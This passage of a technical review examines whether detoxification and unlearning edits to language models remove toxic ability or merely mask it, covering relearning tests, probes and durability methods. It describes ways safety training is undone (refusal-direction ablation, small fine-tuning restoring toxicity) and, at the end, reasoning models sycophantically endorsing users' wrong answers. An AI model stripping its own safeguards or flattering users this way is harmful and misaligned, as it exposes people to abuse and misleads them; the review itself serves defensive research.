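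They conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disruption anywhere in the model could bring them back. They also suggest that the masking may be thin because the part of DPO that preserves language quality by keeping the model close to its original also spreads the change thinly. Both ideas fit the mechanism, but the study didn't randomly disrupt its DPO models or train them without that constraint. The finding that many neurons contribute to the reduction in toxicity is much better supported than the prediction that the reduction is fragile.

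### A small model in which every feature can be traced

Nobody knows exactly which internal signals make up "toxicity" in a language model. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) avoids this problem by using a tiny network with predefined features. The network takes 16 numbers, compresses them into 4, then uses those 4 to approximate the original 16. Each input number represents a feature and is usually zero, meaning the feature is absent. Two features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along one internal axis, so removing that axis would destroy both.

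They trained the network to keep B's output near zero, at first with the squeezing stage frozen. If one ignores the other 14 features, B's output is

max(0, q · (B − A) + b)

where q is how strongly the output responds and b is a constant called the bias. Take q = 0.5 and b = −0.6. Even when B is 1 and A is absent, the sum is −0.1 and the output is zero. Raise the bias back to −0.1, and the same input gives 0.4, while an input with only A still gives zero. The information about B was there all along, just below the threshold.

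The real networks behaved much like this. Samanta and colleagues measured how often an input containing B got a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Across 100 networks, the score was 0.505 after suppression and 0.815 after they restored the one bias to its earlier value. Recovery was incomplete, since with a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 36% of the inputs containing B.

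Another attempted repair replaced the threshold with the absolute value of the sum, which made the output larger but got the answer wrong. With the numbers above and the suppressed bias, B alone then gives 0.1, but A alone gives 1.1. The score was 0.159, far worse than guessing. Similarly, a damaged language model that starts swearing at every prompt has not necessarily regained its old ability to produce abuse that fits the context.

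Freezing the first stage guaranteed that the internal signal would survive, so the researchers also let that stage change. Training all the outputs together, with B still suppressed, shrank B's internal contribution from a length of 0.2 to 0.002, and restoring the bias no longer helped. To find out why, they took 30 networks in which B was already suppressed and trained different outputs separately. The probes in the table test whether B can be detected from the internal state. The linear probe draws one straight boundary, while the tree probe can learn more complicated ones.

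| Further training | Length of B's contribution | Linear probe | Tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B absent | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| B's output only | 0.176 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Most of the erasure came from training the outputs that the network was supposed to keep. B varied independently of the other features, so its signal could only make their reconstruction worse. If B shifts another output by e × B, it adds e² × (the variance of B) to that output's average squared error, and training can reduce this error by shrinking e. When B never appeared in the inputs, it added no error, and its contribution stayed the same.

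This suggests that the retain loss in constrained unlearning can sometimes weaken the ability a developer wants to remove, as well as protect it. I don't expect this to help much with toxicity. A retain set of clean comments contains little abuse, so it resembles the case where B was absent. Toxicity is also not independent of ordinary language. A signal for hostility helps a model predict an angry but civil reply, so training tends to preserve it. This is a guess about language models, and Samanta and colleagues say their experiments do not show that unlearning works the same way in such models.

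However, unlearning can both hide knowledge and change a language model more deeply. RMU, which scrambles internal states on the texts to be forgotten, seems to do both when the target is hazardous knowledge. Part of its effect comes from a disruptive signal that makes the model incoherent. Removing that signal makes the model coherent again and restores a good part of the lost knowledge, but not all of it.

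### A few neurons or many

If a few neurons held the whole ability to produce abuse, a developer could remove them and leave nothing to recover. The DPO results don't show whether a few neurons do, because training may not change the parts of the model that store the ability.

The location of toxic ability also varies between models. Beniwal and Singh compared how strongly each layer responds to toxic and neutral text in models of 1 to 3 billion weights. The largest differences were in early layers in Qwen2.5 and TinyLlama, but in late layers in Llama 3.2. They describe toxicity as dispersed across components in their results, but suggest in their conclusion that toxic knowledge is localised. The results better support the first description. Even in Qwen2.5, where a small share of neurons in each high-scoring layer had very large differences, those layers were spread across much of the early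 part of the network, with more near the end.

The probes that Atil and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B also point to a widely spread signal. In layer 11, many of the state's dimensions contributed to the toxicity direction, and no small group dominated. But the training penalized large probe weights, which tends to spread the weights across many dimensions even when a few would be enough.

Swapping internal states gives more direct evidence about what causes harmful output. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) ran Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differed by a few words. They replaced part of the model's state on the harmful request with the matching part from the harmless one, then measured how far the next-token probabilities moved towards the harmless case. Late layers had the largest effect,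 mostly through their MLPs. Early attention layers seemed to matter for understanding the request.

When the researchers replaced small blocks of neurons one at a time, no block stood out. They took this as a sign that very few neurons control harmful output. It seems more natural to conclude that many neurons do, since an ability spread over many neurons would also survive the replacement of any small block. Another problem is that part of the measured difference between the two runs may be the start of a refusal, since chat models often refuse harmful requests.

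The best evidence that a small set of weights helps produce harmful answers comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They searched for such weights in chat models of 8 to 32 billion weights. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely harmful answers would become if it were set to zero, then excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary instructions. Zeroing 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights (about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that normally get past a model's refusals. Zeroing random weights of similar size did not have this effect.

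Different kinds of harm also shared some of these weights. Changing the weights chosen using only requests about malware also reduced hate speech. This is encouraging for a developer whose toxic examples don't cover every kind of abuse, but the tests measured compliance with harmful requests, not the insults that GPT-2 spontaneously adds when completing a sentence.

Orgad and colleagues found such a separation mainly in models with safety training. In the original versions of Llama 3.1 8B and other models, reducing harmful answers damaged general ability much more. The separation was also missing in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. A model trained only to continue text, such as GPT-2, may therefore have no small set of weights that a developer can remove to reduce toxicity without losing much general ability.

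Even in the safety-trained models, this small set of weights is necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. When the researchers kept only those weights and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed, because a harmful answer also requires grammar, knowledge and the other abilities used in ordinary answers. Fine-tuning on harmful answers largely restored the behaviour. The set seems to be a necessary part of producing harmful answers more than a store of toxic ability, and the rest of the model can apparently rebuild it.

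This result also shows that nearly unchanged weights are weak evidence that an ability remains. Pruning left at least 99.999% of the weights unchanged but still disabled much of the behaviour. In the DPO study, the return of toxicity after a small adjustment is far stronger evidence than the cosine similarity of 0.99.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe trained on an edited model's internal states may still be able to tell toxic text from clean text. This shows only that the states carry information about whether the text is toxic, not that the model can still produce toxic text. Some of that information is present in the words themselves, since even a classifier that only counts words can detect a slur.

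A model can still recognise abuse after becoming less able or less inclined to produce it. The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned became much worse at answering harmful requests, but could still identify them, refuse them and explain the risks. Recognition can even improve while a model becomes less inclined to write abuse. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models were consistently better at detecting toxicity than their base models.

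In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argue that earlier work often confused the ability to recognize toxic text with the ability to produce it when it tried to prevent toxic output by suppressing neurons that respond to toxic text. Their method, EigenShift, changes only the final layer, which turns the last internal state into token probabilities. It weakens the directions that were most active just before the model wrote a toxic token. In Llama 2 7B, toxic output fell from 11.1% to 4.7%, while perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.8.

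This edit changes only the final layer, so for any given text, the internal states before that layer are identical in the original and edited models. A probe on those states must therefore give the same scores for both models, although the edited model produces toxic text less than half as often. For the same reason, the probe's scores cannot show whether the edit is easy or hard to reverse.

Recognizing toxic text and writing it are not fully separate abilities. In GPT-2, a direction researchers found by classifying comments also changed what the model wrote, even if part of the effect was simply fewer swearwords. How much a signal that survives unlearning would speed up relearning depends on whether the part of the model that generates abuse can still use it.

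A failed probe also doesn't prove that the ability is gone. In the small network, the linear probe had dropped to chance accuracy while the tree probe still detected B. Adding a little noise to the internal state reduced the tree probe to chance too, so the remaining signal was faint but still present. Developers are most likely to conclude wrongly that the ability is gone when they reuse a probe that guided the edit. The nine-layer method of Atil and colleagues trains the model until the original probes stop working along their chosen directions, so the failure of those probes shows little more than that the training met its target.

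Accuracy figures also need a baseline. If nine in ten comments in a test set are harmless, a probe that labels every comment harmless is right 90% of the time, so 94% accuracy is only a small improvement. On a balanced sample of comments, Shaik and colleagues found that individual neurons chosen as toxicity detectors scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and whole layers scored 0.63.

A more informative check would train new linear and flexible probes separately on the edited model and on a model that had seen far less toxic text. If the scores were similar, the probes could be detecting ordinary knowledge of language, and the result would be weak evidence of a hidden ability to write abuse. A higher score in the edited model would be a warning sign, but the developer would still have to train the model further to find out how quickly the toxic behaviour returns.

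## Whether toxicity returns after further training

A relearning test measures how easily a suppressed behaviour comes back. A researcher scores the edited model's output for toxicity, trains the model a little further, and scores its output again on the same prompts. The extra training can use a few toxic examples from the forget set, as someone trying to restore the toxicity would, or harmless text, as a company might when adapting the model to its own work.

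No published study appears to have tested whether toxicity returns when a model is trained further after contrastive task vector subtraction or constrained unlearning. Ilharco et al. (2022) and Atil et al. (2026) both measured toxicity only immediately after their edits. The available evidence comes from other methods of changing a model, and mostly from small models.

### Telling recovery from new learning

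If T is a model's toxicity score, a simple summary of the test is

share of the reduction lost = (T_retrained − T_edited) / (T_original − T_edited)

Suppose an edit lowers a model's toxicity score from 0.50 to 0.20, and training on ten toxic examples then raises it to 0.35. The model has lost half of the reduction. Any capable model can learn abuse, and even one that had never read an insult would become more toxic after training on ten of them. The loss therefore does not show that half of the toxic ability was still in the weights.

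The test therefore needs a control model that has similar general ability, never had the toxic ability, and gets the same training. If the control's score also rises from 0.20 to 0.34, nearly all of the edited model's rise could be new learning. If the control reaches only 0.22, most of the edited model's rise is probably recovery.

Comparing how much training each model needs to reach the same toxicity score is better still. If the edited model reaches a score of 0.40 after 20 steps and the control needs 400, the edit was shallow. If both need about 400, the ability was gone for the purposes of removal. This comparison requires a curve of toxicity against training steps. A single measurement can't show how fast the score was rising, so an edit may look durable only because the researchers stopped training too early. A commenter on *unlearning needs to be more selective progress report*,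 a post on the forum LessWrong, asked for such curves for this reason.

For toxicity, the closest thing to such a control is a small model trained on filtered text, like those of Longpre and colleagues. The clean copy used to build a contrastive vector would be a poor control because it starts from the same base model as the toxic copy and so has already been trained on the same abusive text.

When the further training uses harmless data, the unedited model given the same training is a useful second control. Training on harmless text can itself raise or lower a model's toxicity, and only this comparison separates that effect from the loss of the edit.

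### How REPO edits a model

In early 2026, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues ran the most thorough relearning test of detoxification so far, on their own method and four others. Their method, representation erasure-based preference optimization (REPO), is designed to make the model's internal states on toxic text indistinguishable from its states on clean text.

REPO uses the pairs of clean and toxic continuations from the earlier study of DPO in GPT-2. The first of its two losses protects ordinary behaviour:

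L_retain = average over tokens of KL(original model's next-token probabilities ‖ edited model's)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. REPO computes it on the prompts with their clean continuations.

The second loss comes from a discriminator, a small two-layer network that reads the internal state at a single token, just before the model's final layer of weights turns it into token probabilities. The discriminator estimates the probability q that the token belongs to a toxic text. Its loss is −ln q on toxic texts and −ln(1 − q) on clean ones. The two networks then train against each other:

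- the discriminator minimises L_disc
- the language model minimises α · L_retain − (1 − α) · L_disc

The minus sign means the language model's loss falls when the discriminator's loss rises. If the discriminator gives a toxic token q = 0.9, the discriminator's loss is 0.11. If the language model changes the state so that q falls to 0.5, that loss rises to 0.69. Once the discriminator can do no better than 0.5 on any token, the states contain no information about toxicity that it can use. In practice, both networks train in the same pass, and the software reverses the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the language model.

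This should change what the model writes because the raw scores for the next token are a fixed function of the last internal state, Wh + b. If the state halfway through an insult matches the state halfway through a civil reply, the model gives the next word the same probabilities in both cases. L_retain keeps the clean states roughly in place, so training mostly moves the toxic ones. Without L_retain, training could prevent the discriminator from telling the two apart by making every state equally meaningless.

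An ablation on GPT-2 Small supports this account. Training only on the clean continuations, with ordinary cross-entropy, lowered toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts* from 0.51 to 0.45 and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 28 to 46. REPO lowered toxicity to 0.19 and left perplexity at 28.

The discriminator's strength also mattered. With a one-layer discriminator, toxicity fell only to 0.24, presumably because the states still carried a signal that a linear boundary couldn't detect. A larger discriminator than REPO's might detect more.

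REPO keeps the balance α fixed throughout training, so it sets no explicit limit on how much ability the model loses. It is closely related to constrained unlearning but is not an example of it.

### After ten toxic examples

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Gemma 2B, none of which had instruction or safety training. They compared REPO with DPO, RMU, negative preference optimization (NPO) and circuit breakers. NPO makes the toxic continuation less likely than it was under the original model, while also training on clean text. Circuit breakers push the model's internal states on toxic text away from their original directions.

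For the relearning test, they drew ten toxic examples at random from the forget set and trained each edited model on them three times over. They repeated this with three different draws and averaged the results. The table gives Perspective scores for GPT-2 Medium on the challenging prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, where the original model scored 0.513. The shares in the fourth column come from the formula above.

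| GPT-2 Medium | After the edit | After ten toxic examples | Share of the reduction lost | After harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 29% | 0.207 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 46% | 0.237 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 52% | 0.245 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 67% | 0.362 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 191% | 0.314 |

DPO and NPO performed almost as well as REPO right after the edit, but each lost about half of its benefit after further training on just ten examples, which took at most 30 weight updates. The ten examples were continuations of Wikipedia sentences, while the test prompts came from web text, so the models had not simply memorised a few insults and repeated them in the same contexts.

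(The paper's discussion of these results cites the wrong rows of its own table. It gives 0.119 as REPO's score on the Wikipedia-based prompts after toxic training, but that is the figure for harmless training. The correct one is 0.169.)

On Gemma 2B, REPO lost 15% of its reduction in toxicity and DPO lost 25%. The Gemma results for NPO and circuit breakers are weak evidence about durability, because neither method had reduced toxicity much to begin with. NPO had lowered the score only from 0.486 to 0.439, and circuit breakers only to 0.412. Because NPO's reduction was so small, a rise of just 0.022 in its score amounted to a 47% loss.

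The researchers also varied the number of toxic examples from 10 to 50 on GPT-2 Small, and REPO's models stayed less toxic than DPO's and NPO's throughout. REPO's models were still the least toxic when the researchers tried to bring back the toxicity without retraining, though one of these methods raised GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score slightly more than retraining on ten examples had.

It is unclear how much of this is recovery, because the study included no control that had never been toxic and did not train the unedited models on the same ten examples. After training on ten examples, the circuit-breaker model scored 0.678, well above its 0.513 before editing. RMU on Gemma ended at 0.579, compared with 0.486 originally. A model can't recover more toxicity than it had, so the extra training must have taught these models something new or interacted badly with the damage from the edit. The same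 could be true of some of the rise under DPO, NPO and REPO.

Toxicity may therefore have risen less after REPO because the edit left the model with less ability to produce toxic text, or because it made the model slower to learn from toxic examples of any kind. Either would be useful to someone releasing a model, but only the first would be evidence of removal.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues favour the first reading and point out that REPO changed the weights much more than DPO or NPO did, especially in later layers. They cite earlier work that linked larger changes to greater resistance. But on GPT-2 Medium, they trained REPO for the same number of passes as DPO and NPO but at five times the learning rate. With a higher rate, DPO might have changed the weights more and resisted better. A high rate alone isn't enough, since circuit breakers used ten times REPO's rate and did worst.

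Their measurements of individual neurons are also evidence against erasure. In the neurons most aligned with toxicity, the trigger and output vectors kept almost exactly their original directions, but the strength of the neurons' responses to toxic text changed. REPO changed these responses more than DPO did, but it still appears to bypass the toxic features, as DPO does, and leave them in the model.

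### After harmless training

Training on harmless examples restored very little toxicity in GPT-2 Medium. The largest rise was 0.015, for NPO, and REPO's score moved by 0.001. (The paper gives the number of harmless examples as 1,000 in one place and 100 in another.)

The DPO version of Gemma is an apparent exception. Its score rose from 0.244 to 0.304 after harmless training, exactly the score it reached after toxic training. Its scores after the two kinds of training are also identical on the Wikipedia-based prompts. Two different sets of training text are unlikely to give the same results to three decimal places twice, so this may be a copying error. If the figures are right, harmless training undid a quarter of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

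The test with harmless examples was also mild. The examples came from the clean half of the data used to make the edits, so the extra training largely repeated part of the earlier training. A language model had generated the clean continuations by choosing the most likely token at each step, so a similar model would have little to learn from them. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own documents trains it on text that is far less familiar to the model.

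An older study found less reassuring results in that situation. For *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) trained low-rank adapters for six small chat models that their developers had already tuned. They made one pass through Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, on a graphics card of the kind available on free tiers. They then gave each model 2,400 prompts, mostly from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and counted the outputs that a hate-speech classifier scored above 0.5.

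| Toxic outputs | Base model | Developer's chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

In five of the six models, further training on harmless data undid much or all of the developers' work to reduce toxicity. Gemma 2B ended up more toxic than its base model. On the thousand prompts most likely to elicit abuse, its rate of toxic output rose from 1.5% to 14.6%. Llama 2 hardly changed.

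Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible explanations and a way to tell them apart. If the new training undoes a model's safety training, its toxicity rate should drift back towards that of its own base model. If models instead learn new behaviour from the new data, their toxicity rates should all become similar.

Neither a return to the base model's toxicity nor convergence on a level set by the training data fits the results perfectly. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 ended just below their base models, but Gemma 2B ended above its own and Llama 2 stayed far below. All six models started between 0.6% and 6.3% and finished between 5.8% and 8.8%, which looks like convergence. However, the four base models were between 5.0% and 9.2%, so both explanations would lead to similar results. Training the base models on Dolly as well would have helped distinguish them. If base Gemma 2B had also reached 8.8%,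 the data would be the likelier cause.

The team also tested models that volunteers had fine-tuned and shared online, and found the changes in toxicity hard to predict. A customer-support version of Gemma 2B produced toxic text 2.4% of the time, and a version trained on general instructions did so 6.7% of the time. A version of Gemma 2 altered to stop it refusing requests was barely more toxic than the original, at 0.8%.

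These models had been through their developers' instruction and safety training, which changes a model differently from subtracting a vector or making a constrained edit. The study still shows that a model can lose its low toxicity score through training that nobody intended to be harmful. An edited model needs testing on realistic new data as well as on the clean half of its own training set.

### When the behaviour returns and the edit remains

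Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found that behaviour can return after further training even when the edit is almost unchanged. They studied refusals and short answers, not toxicity, in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. If the same is true of toxicity, its return would not be enough to show that later training had reversed the edit.

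Their edits remove or strengthen a direction in the model's internal states. To find the direction for refusal, they took the average state on prompts that elicit refusals, subtracted the average on prompts that don't, and scaled the difference to length 1. Call the result d. For each weight matrix W that writes to the internal state, they then computed

W_edited = W − a · d dᵀW

With a = 1, the edited matrix can no longer write anything along d. Smaller values of a weaken the direction without removing it.

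This edit made the models comply with harmful requests, reducing their average refusal rate on 100 such requests from 90% to 6%. The researchers then fine-tuned every weight for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers in which roughly one answer in a thousand is a refusal. The refusal rate rose to 61%. With reinforcement learning on another dataset, it was only 7%.

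To see whether fine-tuning had undone the edit, they measured how strongly the matrices wrote along d at each stage:

recovery = (|dᵀW_retrained| − |dᵀW_edited|) / (|dᵀW_original| − |dᵀW_edited|)

A recovery of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the original strength is back. For example, let d be (1, 0) and let one column of W be (3, 4). The edit changes the column to (0, 4). If later training moves it to (0.03, 4.5), the recovery is only 0.01. But the second number has changed by much more, and it could be helping to produce a refusal through a direction other than d.

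Across all 20 runs, the average recovery in the weights was 0.004. Even in the runs where refusals came back, it averaged 0.010 and never reached 0.02. Models with more behavioural recovery did not show significantly more recovery in the weights. Glass and colleagues conclude that further training restored the behaviour without undoing the edit, but they did not identify the mechanism.

As a control, they gave unedited models the same fine-tuning. Refusals rose only from 90% to 94%, which they take as confirmation that the edited models really were recovering. The control is weaker than it seems, because four of the five unedited models already refused at least 96% of the requests and had almost no room to rise. The fifth, SOLAR, went from 60% to 79%, so OpenOrca may teach some refusal to any model that lacks it. Fine-tuning a model with no previous safety training would have been a better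 test of how much refusal OpenOrca teaches.

Fine-tuning can undo an edit. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), which proposes a defence, compared the directions of weight changes in a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with NPO. Later fine-tuning turned the total change away from the unlearning direction and towards its opposite. This experiment differs from the steering experiments in method, behaviour and training data, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrasting results.

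For a contrastive task vector c, a developer could measure reversal directly. The edit subtracts λc, so if later training changes the weights by U, the fraction of the edit it has undone is

(U · c) / (λ|c|²)

This equals 1 when U = λc. But a value near zero would be poor evidence that the edit still works, because in a model with billions of weights, a change made for almost any purpose will be nearly at right angles to c, whether or not toxic output has returned. To check whether it has, the developer has to generate text and score it for toxicity.

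### The closest tests of the two methods

The nearest result for constrained unlearning concerns harmful answers. In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained models they had edited with CKU, the method that locks the weights responsible for useful answers. They retrained with low-rank adapters for three passes through the data and counted how often the models refused harmful requests, including jailbreaks.

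| Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusal rate | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.6% | 70.7% |
| Edited with CKU | 93.5% | 80.3% |

How much of CKU's benefit survived further training depends on the comparison. CKU had raised the refusal rate by 13.9 points. After further training, the edited model's refusal rate was still 9.6 points higher than that of an unedited model given the same training, so it kept about 69% of its advantage. Compared with its own rate before that training, the edited model lost 13.2 points, or 95% of the gain, but the unedited model also refused less after the same training.

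The results differ on a second measure, for which another language model rated the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. On this measure, CKU's advantage on Llama grew slightly, from 0.99 to 1.14. On Qwen3-8B, it shrank from 1.13 to 0.40, while the advantage in refusals held steady at about 22 points. The edited Qwen model still refused more often, but the answers it did give had become much more harmful.

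It is also unclear what the retraining data contained, because the paper describes it as a subset of the forget set in one place and as benign in another. The result is more worrying if the data was benign, since retraining on the forget set would cause some of the damage through new learning. Neither measure counts toxic language, so CKU's effect on abuse after retraining remains untested.

No test, even an indirect one, shows whether toxicity returns when a model edited with contrastive task vectors is trained further. The developer can make a rough prediction from the amount of training that went into the vector. Suppose the toxic copy took 1,000 steps to train and the edit used λ = 0.5. If retraining on the same toxic text moved the weights along the same path at the same speed, about 500 steps would cancel the toxic part of the edit. The real number could easily be much lower, since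 the steering experiments show that behaviour can return without retracing the edit.

Testing whether toxicity returns would take little more compute than building the vector. The developer would train the edited model, the unedited model and a small model trained from scratch on filtered text on the same toxic examples, and measure toxicity every few steps. The filtered model should be close in size to the edited one, because larger models may learn from fewer examples. It would also help to train on one kind of abuse and test on another. If training on insults leads the edited model to produce threats but not the filtered one, the edited model must be drawing on something it learned before the edit.

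## Making removal last, and deciding when suppression is enough

REPO kept more of its effect than DPO after ten toxic examples, but it still lost some. Other researchers have tried to make edits last by moving the weights further, copying the edited behaviour into a new model, simulating later fine-tuning, or rearranging internal states. None of the experiments below tested durability on toxic output, so applying their results to it is partly guesswork.

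### Moving the weights further away

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the data to be forgotten. The retrained model is an ideal comparison that toxicity research lacks. They trained a ResNet-18 network on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, then made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. A model retrained without those pictures recognised just under half of them, and several unlearning methods reduced the original model's accuracy on them to about the same level.

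The researchers then trained every model a little further on the retained pictures alone. The retrained model stayed at about 50%. Models that had unlearned with methods such as circuit breakers rose to nearly 100%, so their weights must still have contained information about the forgotten pictures.

This test works only for unusual pictures. A model that has never seen a particular picture of a typical airplane will still recognise the airplane, so the retrained model starts near 100% accuracy and has nothing to recover. Much abuse is probably typical in this sense, since a model can assemble a common insult from ordinary words.

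Forgetting lasted longer in models whose weights had moved further from the original. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed three methods to separate the two models:

- **Weight distortion** adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the model by training on retained data.
- **Weight-distance regularisation** trains on retained data while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- **Connectivity-based fine-tuning** raises the loss halfway between the original and new weights, so that a straight path back passes through worse models.

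The first two methods resisted relearning best. The third changed the weights less and resisted relearning less. The methods reduced accuracy on new pictures, which was lowest for the most resistant ones.

Moving the weights a long way does not by itself remove an ability. The neuron from the earlier example adds max(0, k · h) · v to the internal state. Multiplying k by 100 and dividing v by 100 moves the weights a long way but leaves the output exactly the same. Similarly, adding a random vector to GPT-2 Large did not change its toxicity. Noise probably helps because it damages everything, and the repair training then rebuilds only what the retained data requires. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes this further by repeatedly blending the weights with random ones.

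For a language model, the repair would need broad data and a lot of training. It would also conflict with constrained methods that keep the edit small. With a contrastive vector, raising λ ruins the text before it adds much distance.

### Copying the behaviour into a new model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that two models can behave almost identically and still learn a removed ability at very different speeds. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities in both languages until the two almost agreed. When they trained it on Korean again, it learned much faster than the English-only model. But a model trained from random weights to match the same probabilities learned Korean about as slowly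 as the English-only one.

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. A neuron that an edit has bypassed adds nothing to those outputs, so distillation does not train the new model to recreate it. Bypassing a neuron and then distilling the model comes closer to removal in the strict sense than any other edit discussed here.

Distilling into a blank model costs nearly as much as training from scratch. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the edited model and then repairs it by distillation:

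θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_edited + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the edited model to discard. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.3, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.218. A larger α slows relearning but requires more compute for the repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. In Gemma 2 2B, it also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower and some rival methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

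Toxicity would be harder than Korean to keep out of the distilled model. If the edited model still writes occasional abuse, the distilled model can learn it, and it must also learn the ordinary words and idioms that abuse uses. Still, a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one could edit the large one first with little extra work.

### Training against later fine-tuning

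Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), the defence proposed in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, prepares a model for fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. It minimises

L_unlearn + λ · (dL_other/dw)², with the derivative taken at w = 1

L_unlearn is the usual combination of forget and retain losses. L_other is the loss on an unrelated dataset, here school mathematics problems, and w is a dummy multiplier on the model's raw output scores. The penalty is small when scaling those scores up or down would hardly change the loss. This is a rough way to encourage a model that later training on such data would change little. The penalty tests only the effect of scaling, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist other kinds of change.

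The researchers added ILU to two unlearning methods and tested Zephyr-7B on dangerous biology questions, where random guessing gets 25% right. The third column shows the average accuracy across three points during fine-tuning on each of six ordinary tasks.

| Questions answered correctly | Before further training | During ordinary fine-tuning | After training on 60 forget examples |
|---|---|---|---|
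| Original model | 64% | 63% | not reported |
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% | 46% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% | 50% |

ILU protected the models well against ordinary fine-tuning, including on tasks it hadn't used in training, but it was weaker against deliberate relearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation did better there, keeping RMU's figure to 40%. This method searches for weights where small changes have little effect on forgetting.

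ILU also takes longer. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, NPO took 15 minutes alone and 118 minutes with ILU. TAR, which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training, was equally durable against ordinary fine-tuning but took 7,442 minutes, or about five days.

The paper explains ILU's success by the angle between two task vectors, the weight change from unlearning and the weight change from later fine-tuning. A cosine of −1 means that fine-tuning moved the weights in exactly the opposite direction to unlearning, and 0 means that it moved them at right angles. The cosine was −0.41 for NPO and 0.09 for ILU. If the two changes had been equal in length, fine-tuning would have undone 41% of NPO's change and none of ILU's.

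A second angle fits the explanation less well. The paper treats similarity to the direction in which fine-tuning moves the original model as a sign that unlearning is being reversed, but that similarity was higher for ILU (0.36) than for NPO (0.16). The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence for ILU than the geometry is.

A developer could adapt ILU for toxicity by replacing the mathematics problems with text similar to what customers will fine-tune on. Nobody has reported doing this yet.

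### Separating the internal states

Contrastive representation regularisation (CLReg) pushes the internal states for forget examples away from those for retain examples. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add it to existing unlearning losses. For each forget text, they average the model's internal states over the tokens and compare the result with two others, one from a paraphrase of the same text and one from a retain text. The loss falls as

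similarity to the paraphrase − similarity to the retain text

rises. If the similarities start at 0.8 and 0.7, the gap is only 0.1. Training might change them to 0.9 and 0.2, after which a forget loss can act on the forget texts with less effect on the others.

Tang and Khanna tested relearning on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned facts about TOFU's invented authors, retraining it on 40 of the forget examples. After unlearning with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the model needed only 32 steps to recover 53% of what it had lost. CLReg slowed this recovery in all three runs. With GradDiff, CLReg cut a measure of recovery from 0.38 to 0.13. With NPO, the model relearned little even without CLReg, and the measure went from 0.07 to 0.08. They conclude that CLReg slows relearning but does not prevent it. CLReg added 34–49% to the training time.

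REPO is designed to make toxic and clean states indistinguishable, while CLReg would make them easier to tell apart. Separating them could help a model that has to recognise abuse, but later training might also use a clear toxic signal to restore toxic output. No study has compared the two on toxicity. Paraphrasing would also need care, since a polite rewrite of an insult is no longer toxic.

### Removing a tendency: the case of deception

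Most of these tests concern facts, but toxicity is mainly a tendency. The closest recent parallel is *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, September 2026), by the same two researchers. It studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Both often endorsed a user's wrong answer to a question they could otherwise answer correctly, when given a system prompt instructing them to please the user.

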